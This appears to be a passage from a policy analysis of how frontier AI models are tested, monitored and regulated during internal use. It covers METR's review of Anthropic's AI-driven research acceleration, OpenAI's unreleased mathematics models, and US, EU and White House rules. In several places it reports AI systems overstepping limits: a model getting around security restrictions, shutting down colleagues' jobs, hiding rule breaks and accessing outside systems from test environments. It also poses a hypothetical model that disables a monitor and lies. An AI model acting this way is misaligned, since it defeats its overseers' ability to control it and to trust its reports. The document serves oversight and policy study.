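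Bot Mutiny's summary of METR's discussion gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the comparison would understate its progress. Brinsa adds that the baseline is also a problem because Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, and any return to normal after that would look like acceleration.

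All this makes "about twice" a reasonable but imprecise central estimate. The benchmark evidence alone is compatible with very little acceleration. METR was more confident because it had seen other evidence, much of which readers can't see.

The finding is also limited to "well-specified tasks". Most of the evidence comes from work with clear answers, such as programming problems that a test can grade. AP (2026) omitted this limit when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR did not establish that models were improving twice as fast at choosing research directions or managing long projects with unclear goals, where its Frontier Risk Report had found agents much weaker.

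### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. By October 2026, it guessed that AI accounted for most of the speedup, perhaps about 80%. METR called this a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure.

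The interviews help explain how AI could have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more. Staff also described early signs of AI working more independently in some parts of model training. Another researcher thought hiring, rather than AI assistance, was probably the biggest cause of the speedup.

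The 80% figure is easy to misread. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. AI then makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times (2/1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be.

Staff gave a much higher estimate for their own work, saying on average in informal Slack polls that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People often misjudge their own productivity, and those who like the tool most may be the most likely to vote.

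Even so, a worker could be 12 times faster without the company's progress speeding up nearly as much. Researchers still have to wait for training runs, and some experiments lead nowhere however quickly someone sets them up. If AI made 45% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 55% unchanged, all the work together would take 0.55 + 0.45/12, or about 59%, of the original time. That is a speedup of 1.7, matching the figure implied by METR's estimate. The 45% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows that the polls and METR's estimate need not conflict.

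Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This probably matters more than the present speed. The speedup could grow quickly if the slow 55% in the example is work that a better model could also take over, but better models would help much less if it is time spent waiting for computer chips.

### The factor of two, in public and in private

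Anthropic had addressed the same question in its August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its production systems, and that AI assistance made its research significantly faster. It did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

METR also read the private version, which Brinsa compares with the public one. Anthropic wrote publicly that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

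METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism seems right, because a reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined a speedup of 1.3 or 1.5. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so the public wording drew attention to a distinction that Anthropic could not measure.

The public statement could still have been true. Anthropic was comparing its research with what it would have achieved without AI, and METR's central figures for October imply that AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than two. Anthropic also had a reason to expect that its estimate was too high. But it was wrong to tell the public that the speedup had not reached two without adding that it might have.

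In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, the METR researcher who led the four-company pilot, went further after reading the assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy (quoted by Mowshowitz).

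METR published its review on November 5, 113 days after July 15. In that time, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's managers had the private estimate throughout and could have acted on it, but legislators, other companies and the public could not use it as an early warning.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR could freely share its most general conclusions about risk, but it reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described the other important redactions in the text. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

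According to Mowshowitz, the removed material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't check the analysis behind one of the assessment's most important findings, that METR found nothing obvious to prevent further acceleration.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, similarly said on X that the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their own work. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

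This argument is serious because METR was studying how Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, and a full account might help others do the same, which would increase the danger the assessment was meant to measure. But the same information is also worth a great deal of money to Anthropic. There are safety and commercial reasons for the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell which reason led to any particular one.

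In October 2025 METR had helped with this problem by comparing Anthropic's redacted and unredacted reports and judging whether the stated reasons for the redactions were sound and whether the company had weighed them fairly against the public interest. It found the redactions small and reasonable. It also persuaded Anthropic to disclose that it had shared an estimate of the growth in computing power behind Opus 4. In November 2026 the redactions were much larger, and METR reported Anthropic's reason for them without endorsing it.

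METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of the evidence as well as its accuracy in reporting it.

Cotra had argued in September that outside investigators should avoid this. Her example of good practice was METR's August report on how OpenAI's models had hacked into Hugging Face. She wrote that anyone who read it carefully could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. Readers of the Anthropic assessment are much less able to interpret the evidence behind it.

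There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It took no money from Anthropic, and Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed. Mowshowitz also thinks METR was implying that the hidden evidence made a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, since METR relied heavily on the hidden evidence, but evidence with several plausible interpretations could also have made the team less certain.

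Other people could check the hidden evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full assessment from Anthropic. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, could request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic is also working with other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture. If a second group with the same access reached the same conclusion as METR, readers would have a much better reason to believe it.

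EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside the new access for METR staff. Now that Mythos 5.2 is on the market, outsiders can repeat some of the benchmarks and check whether its scores fit the trend METR described, which they can't do for a model Anthropic hasn't released.

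## OpenAI's unreleased mathematics models

Anthropic let METR study its unreleased models, including one called Model 4, through company records. But the public learned of three OpenAI models when OpenAI announced that they had solved hard mathematical problems. One reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The other two disproved famous conjectures in 2026. Anyone with the right training can check a proof, but a correct proof reveals very little about how the model behaves when staff give it other work.

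### The Olympiad model of 2025

A three-person team at OpenAI began the Olympiad project a few months before the contest in July 2025, according to Scientific American. The team wanted its work to help OpenAI build "better models that users can actually use". Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes general-purpose techniques that let the model reason for around 100 minutes, compared with about a tenth of a minute for models a year earlier.

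Alexander Wei, a member of the team, wrote on X that the model was experimental and that OpenAI did not plan to release anything as good at mathematics for several months. The plan covered any model with that level of ability, so OpenAI could have kept to it by using the same techniques in a later product and never releasing the original. It is unclear whether any released model derives from this model, whether staff used it for other work, or whether anyone outside OpenAI tested it for safety.

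METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release that August, and OpenAI probably had the Olympiad model for at least part of that time. METR expected its conclusions about GPT-5 to apply to somewhat stronger models, but readers could not tell whether the Olympiad model was one of these.

### The unit distance model

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model was a new general-purpose one that OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics. Staff had tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems to see whether advanced models could contribute to research. Outside mathematicians checked the proof.

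Staff gave the model the problem about two weeks before the announcement, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. If this counts as real work, first internal use (I) was no later than about May 6. OpenAI called it an evaluation, but it was also research because it produced a publishable proof.

OpenAI soon put the model to wider use. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes "limited, monitored internal use" of the model, which OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods. The model sometimes got around security restrictions to finish its tasks, and OpenAI's own pre-deployment tests had not captured this behaviour.

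OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that tracks a whole session instead of checking each action separately. It restored limited access several weeks before July 20.

OpenAI checked the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This evidence is encouraging but fairly narrow, because OpenAI already knew about all the failures it replayed, and outside testers might have looked for different ones. OpenAI did not mention an outside safety test in either announcement, and it gave no release date.

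The public learned of the model's mathematical ability about two weeks after May 6 and of its misbehaviour about 75 days after the same date.

### The Poincaré model

OpenAI has disclosed much less about the third model. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that if a smooth space can be matched to the four-dimensional sphere continuously, without tearing in either direction, then it can also be matched smoothly, without sharp corners in either direction. Six papers dated December 4, 2026, disprove the conjecture, and the proof-checking program Lean accepted a proof of the main result.

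*OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributes the papers to an unnamed internal model. *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes the model as unreleased.

The model may be one that OpenAI had already discussed. On September 8, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal model had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI had been training this model since August 28 and considered it "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, then its newest flagship.

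A month later OpenAI published many more results from the Navier–Stokes model in the online repository where the Poincaré papers later appeared. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI wrote that it was "working to responsibly release the model" but gave no date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, put the number of papers at 722 and noted on October 7 that the model was still unreleased.

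If the same model disproved the Poincaré conjecture, OpenAI intends to release it, and by December 4 staff had been using some version of it for at least 94 days. If a different model disproved the conjecture, that model's release plans and date of first use are unknown. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, but it is unclear whether that model derives from any of these.

OpenAI did not mention an outside safety test when it announced the Navier–Stokes proof or the October results. It wrote in September that it had kept the monitoring and isolation it uses for all its frontier model evaluations. These precautions are useful, but outsiders cannot tell from OpenAI's statement how well they worked.

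### Five ways to miss a testing window

A model can do a lot of work inside a company before any outsider tests it, even if the company regularly has its products tested before release. The table separates what the record shows from what is only possible.

| How a model can miss the window | Shown or only possible |
|---|---|
| The company never releases it | Only possible for these three models |
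| A successor replaces it before release | Shown for one version of the Navier–Stokes model; only possible for a whole model |
| The released version differs from the one staff use | Shown at Anthropic; only possible for these three models |
| Staff use more computing power or better tools than testers get | Very heavy use of computing power shown; a gap with testers of these three models only possible |
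| The test covers only some risks | Shown for individual tests of GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI may still release the three models, or may already have released versions of them under other names. But an unreleased model usually has no system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both have a section on internal deployment, while the unit distance model has no equivalent document.

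A developer can replace an internally used model within days. The Navier–Stokes agents found their proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them, and in that time the company switched them to a further trained version of the model. An outside tester who received the first version on the day the project began would have had less than four days before OpenAI replaced it, barely enough time for UK AISI's quickest tests.

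Suppose a company replaces its internal model with a new version every 4 days, and a tester takes 14 days to test a version, always starting with the newest. In 28 days the company uses seven versions and the tester examines two. The other five are probably similar to those two, so the results would partly apply to them. The results would apply less well after a sudden improvement, and OpenAI described the Navier–Stokes model as a "step change" in performance.

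Even when a company releases a model, the tester may see a better-behaved version than the one staff used. This happened with Claude Mythos Preview, whose early versions caused all the severe incidents inside Anthropic. It could also happen with the unit distance model, because OpenAI retrained it after the pause. A tester who first received the model in July would have learned little about how it behaved in May.

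Testing sometimes leads a company to change the model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 22 days before release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with its external filters switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The test made the product safer, but it came too late to prevent anything staff might already have done with the earlier variant.

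### Ten thousand agents

Differences in computing power may be the hardest for an outside tester to overcome. The group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had around 10,000 agents working at once, which could message one another and run code. OpenAI used about 130 billion output tokens on the problem, about 1,300 times the 100-million-token limit that UK AISI sets for each attempt at one of its simulated cyberattacks.

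If each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a tester who makes ten attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing a success, while a company that makes 10,000 is almost certain to see one. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but OpenAI's agents shared ideas, and staff passed useful findings from one group to another. That probably helped the agents further, and a tester who can run only single agents would not see the effect.

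Most of the mathematical results took much less computing power, however. OpenAI estimated that the average result in the October collection took about as much as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, puts the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. A tester with a modest budget could therefore have found out that these models were very good at mathematics, but would have been more likely to miss what they could do in a huge coordinated effort.

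Ordinary staff use is also expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI agent time a day at public prices, and one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. There are no public figures for how much outside testers of the three mathematics models could spend, if there were any.

### Tests of one risk at a time

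SecureBio assessed only biological risks. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers only hacking, with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Both scopes are sensible for specialists with limited time. But the unit distance model misbehaved because it kept looking for ways around obstacles during very long tasks, and a tester could give it a full set of biology questions without noticing this behavior.

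Several narrow tests can together give fairly broad coverage. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists outside evaluations of alignment by UK AISI and Apollo Research. UK AISI also evaluated monitorability, which is how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. Coverage is narrower when only one specialist group examines a model, and the public cannot tell whether that is true of any of the three mathematics models.

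### Tests the public may not know about

Outsiders may have tested the models even though OpenAI has not mentioned any such tests. CAISI, for example, has tested unreleased models without naming them, so it could have tested all three without the public knowing.

METR's company-level Frontier Risk Report covered OpenAI's most capable internal models, but its assessment period ended on March 16, 2026, at least seven weeks before staff gave the unit distance problem to the model that solved it. METR may have seen an earlier version of that model. The assessment period also ended before OpenAI began training the Navier–Stokes model in August.

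A test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, like the one METR published in October, can provide evidence about models the testers never use, because the same monitoring may cover whatever models staff are using. It is less useful for a model whose users have special permissions or a separate system.

GPT-6 Astra is probably the best reason not to assume that outside parties will never test OpenAI's unreleased mathematics models. In August, OpenAI credited its ten mathematical results to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". By September 3 the company had published a system card that included evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo, though they may have tested a different version from the one that found the proofs. The same could happen with the Poincaré model, in which case the public would probably first learn of any outside tests from its system card.

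## Laws and pledges that reach internal use

No law required OpenAI to let outsiders test its mathematics models before its staff used them. Four sets of rules and promises have some bearing on models that only staff use: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They differ in what triggers a duty, whether use by staff counts, whether an outsider tests the model or only reads about it, and what the public can see.

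### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

The act defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Employees aren't a third party, so internal use is not deployment. Giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count either, so a company can send a model to METR or UK AISI without triggering the deployment duties.

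The main one of those duties is to publish a transparency report by the time of deployment. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any third-party evaluators. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can serve as the report. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners was very likely deployment under this definition, but the 42 days of staff use before it did not require a report.

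Other parts of SB 53 do reach internal use. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The act doesn't define "extensively", so a company has much the same freedom to interpret the term as it would have with "widespread" in METR's proposal to test before "widespread" internal use.

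According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule and inform the office in writing.

A requirement to summarise "any assessment" does not oblige a company to assess every model, so how much it has to summarise depends largely on how much assessment it promised in its own framework. The legal definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, and in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Early versions of Mythos Preview shut down colleagues' computing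 jobs, which falls well short of that definition.

Developers must separately report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such an incident can easily happen before release. Early versions of Mythos Preview occasionally broke a rule and tried to hide it, but the company is the first to judge whether that showed a materially higher risk.

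SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to test a model. The developer's framework has to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but the developer could probably satisfy this by describing very little. The summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The state's annual public report covers anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents, and does not have to mention the summaries.

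### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments as aligning the act with SB 53.

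New York narrowed its rule when it aligned its act with California's. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "deploy" to include using a frontier model as well as offering it to others, with exceptions for training and evaluation, so ordinary work by staff could have counted as deployment. Under the amended act, as in California, deployment means supplying a model to a third party.

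The amended act still covers internal use in other ways. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. That presumably includes a model used only by engineers in a Manhattan office. The act also largely repeats California's framework duties and apparently its requirement for periodic summaries of risk from internal use, which in New York go to the Department of Financial Services.

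Davis Polk, another law firm, lists New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents among the differences from California's law. The deadline is 12 days shorter than California's, which is a real gain when a model is in constant internal use, at least if the company recognises the incident promptly.

The Department of Financial Services also has broad power to write rules under the act. It might ask for more detail about internal use, such as when a developer's staff first got access to a model. But the amended act requires no outside test, and the department, which regulates banks and insurers, would need to hire staff to do any testing itself.

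### The European Union's AI Act and code of practice

The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A company becomes a provider by placing a model on the European market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, whether or not it charges. The act exempts research, testing and development before that point.

A recital in the EU AI Act says the rules for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Recitals help courts interpret the act but do not create duties.

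The exemption would not cover a company that used an unreleased model to screen European job applicants, because this would affect the applicants' rights. A regulator could also argue that a model is essential to a product if it writes and maintains most of the product's code. The company would reply that its engineers could do the same work without the model, only more slowly. That argument is fairly strong today but will weaken as companies rely more on AI. A model that staff use only for mathematics would almost certainly be exempt.

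Some duties under the EU AI Act begin before a model reaches the market, if the provider intends to release it there. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model and reduce risks from both its development and its sale.

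The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. Signatories do lighter evaluations at chosen points during development and a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show compliance by other means.

Of the four, only the European code has a definite requirement for outside testing. In the full assessment, qualified independent evaluators must test the model in addition to the company's own staff, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

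A company should seldom be able to use the exception for similar models for a new flagship, because a much more capable model is hard to describe as similar. The exception for a failed search for testers is more worrying, because few groups can test the best models and they may all decline if a company offers poor access or very little time.

The company sends the EU's AI Office a detailed report on the model by the time of release. It publishes a summary only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out sensitive information. A company that finishes its independent tests the day before release can comply even if staff have used the model for months. If the company never releases the model, the requirement for independent evaluators never takes effect.

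### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Trump called the two-page document morally binding. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as continued self-regulation. The accord is separate from the voluntary government review of models under Executive Order 14409.

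Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives nearly the full wording. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", and ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
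- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended"
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the response

The Accord's promise to monitor models during training applies whether or not they are released, so the Accord may be broader than the European rules. But it does not define "deployment", and a company that took the word to mean public release could claim that a fully trained model used only by staff is in neither training nor deployment. That reading would be strained, particularly since the promise about hacking followed incidents during testing. Mascellino mentions four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

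The Accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and set dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The White House's statement names SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
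| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. The board committees may well meet before the auditors have found anything, since the standards the auditors would check aren't due until the same day.

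### Whether the auditors would test models

The Accord describes an audit of procedures. An auditor could satisfy it by checking that a monitor is running, that alerts reach a person and that somebody acts on them, without giving the model a task. The December statement is vaguer, saying that the companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. That wording and the Accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" could both include testing models, but neither text requires it, and the companies choose whom to hire.

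A good audit of controls would include some testing, as METR's work on Anthropic's monitoring did. Such an audit reveals whether a company would notice misbehaviour by any model its staff use, including one the auditor has never heard of. It reveals much less about how often a particular model misbehaves or what it can do.

The quality of the audits could vary widely. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or accept a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would profit from stricter accreditation, but the omissions are clear from the Accord's text.

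For internal use, the audit's scope is probably the bigger problem. An auditor who examines only the controls on a company's public products would miss its internal research agents, which may have broader permissions and lighter supervision. The Accord does not require audits to cover these agents.

The text also includes no promise to publish an auditor's findings. It says the four layers will give "the public confidence that the technology is operating as intended", but the reports go to a committee of the company's own board. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told AI companies in October to report incidents, which could give the government some information of its own.

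### Six months of use and no release

Suppose one of the six companies trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Its engineers in California and New York start using the model for research on January 4, 2027, and the company retires it on July 4. The company never offers the model to anyone else or uses it to run a product. The table shows what each set of rules would require.

| | What starts a duty | Whether staff use counts | What outsiders do | What becomes public |
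|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Being a large developer; incidents | Yes, but it is not "deployment" | The state receives summaries and incident reports | The company's general framework |
| RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Yes, but it is not "deployment" | The state receives reports | The company's general framework |
| EU rules | Placing the model on the market | Probably not for this model | Nothing | Nothing about this model |
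| White House Accord | The company's promise | Probably, under controls "during training and deployment" | An auditor checks controls, perhaps including those on this model | Probably only the roadmap for controls |

If the company reports to California at the end of each quarter, the state first hears of any risk assessment on March 31, after 86 days of use. The next summary arrives on June 30, four days before the company retires the model. Officials would have at most two summaries, and might not know which model either one described. A company that chose a six-month schedule might send only one.

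State officials would learn of an incident sooner. If staff discovered on February 1 that the model had disabled a monitor and lied about it, and this met the legal definition of a critical safety incident, the developer would have to notify New York by about February 4 and California by February 16.

Suppose instead that the company sells the model to customers in Europe and the United States on July 4. California and New York then require it to publish a transparency report, and the European code calls for independent tests before the sale, unless an exception applies. The six months of internal use, and any danger they involved, are the same in both cases.

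### The case for confidential reports

Confidential reporting suits internal models well in some respects. A company that won't publicly admit that a model exists can still describe it to an official. The reports are also due on a schedule, so a company can't avoid them by postponing a release.

Companies are probably also more candid in private. Anthropic's private risk report of August 2026 was franker than the public version about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and the public learned this only in November. A state official who received something like the private version in August would have had almost three months' more warning than the public.

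Reports can also cover how staff use a model and what has gone wrong, which a tester with only an API cannot discover. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies. The prospect of an investigation, or of an employee revealing that a report is false, may deter them more.

### Why a report cannot replace a test

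A company can report only what it knows. Anthropic had not yet found the problem with Mythos Preview when the model passed the company's first review, so an honest summary of that review would have reassured the state. OpenAI's own tests likewise missed the way its unit distance model got around security restrictions, so an honest report of those tests would not have revealed it.

A summary is also hard for its reader to question. METR found the weaknesses in Anthropic's case on automated research by examining the evidence in detail, and a short summary would omit most of that detail. California's emergency office mostly prepares for earthquakes, fires and floods, and SB 53 gives it no right to run the model to check a summary.

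An invented example helps show what reports, audits and tests can each add. Suppose a company runs its planned safety tests on 70% of its internal models, and those tests find a certain defect 60% of the time. The company then finds the defect in 42% of the internal models that have it. Suppose also that an outside tester would find the defect 30% of the time, independently of the company.

| Arrangement | Chance that someone finds the defect |
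|---|---|
| The company reports its results to the state | 42% |
| An auditor also makes sure that the company always runs its tests | 60% |
| An outsider tests the model, without an audit | 59% |
| Both an audit and an outside test | 72% |

Reporting doesn't change the first figure, but officials do learn about the defects the company finds. An audit makes the company follow its own procedure but can't find defects that the procedure misses, while the outside test can. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because outsiders often use methods similar to the company's and miss the same things.

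The example also shows why testing alone would be a poor substitute for the other two. A tester with a 30% chance of finding a defect will usually miss it, and the odds are worse when testing time is short or the model can recognise tests. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods used to evaluate them. A legal duty to test every internal checkpoint could overload the few capable testers with models that the company will replace within days.

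Under a more practical rule, a company would tell a regulator before giving many staff a substantially stronger model, and the regulator could choose some of those models for outside testing. Neither state law gives a regulator that power, and Britain was still debating whether to make any testing compulsory. California already collects some of the information such a rule would need, but often after staff have started using the model.
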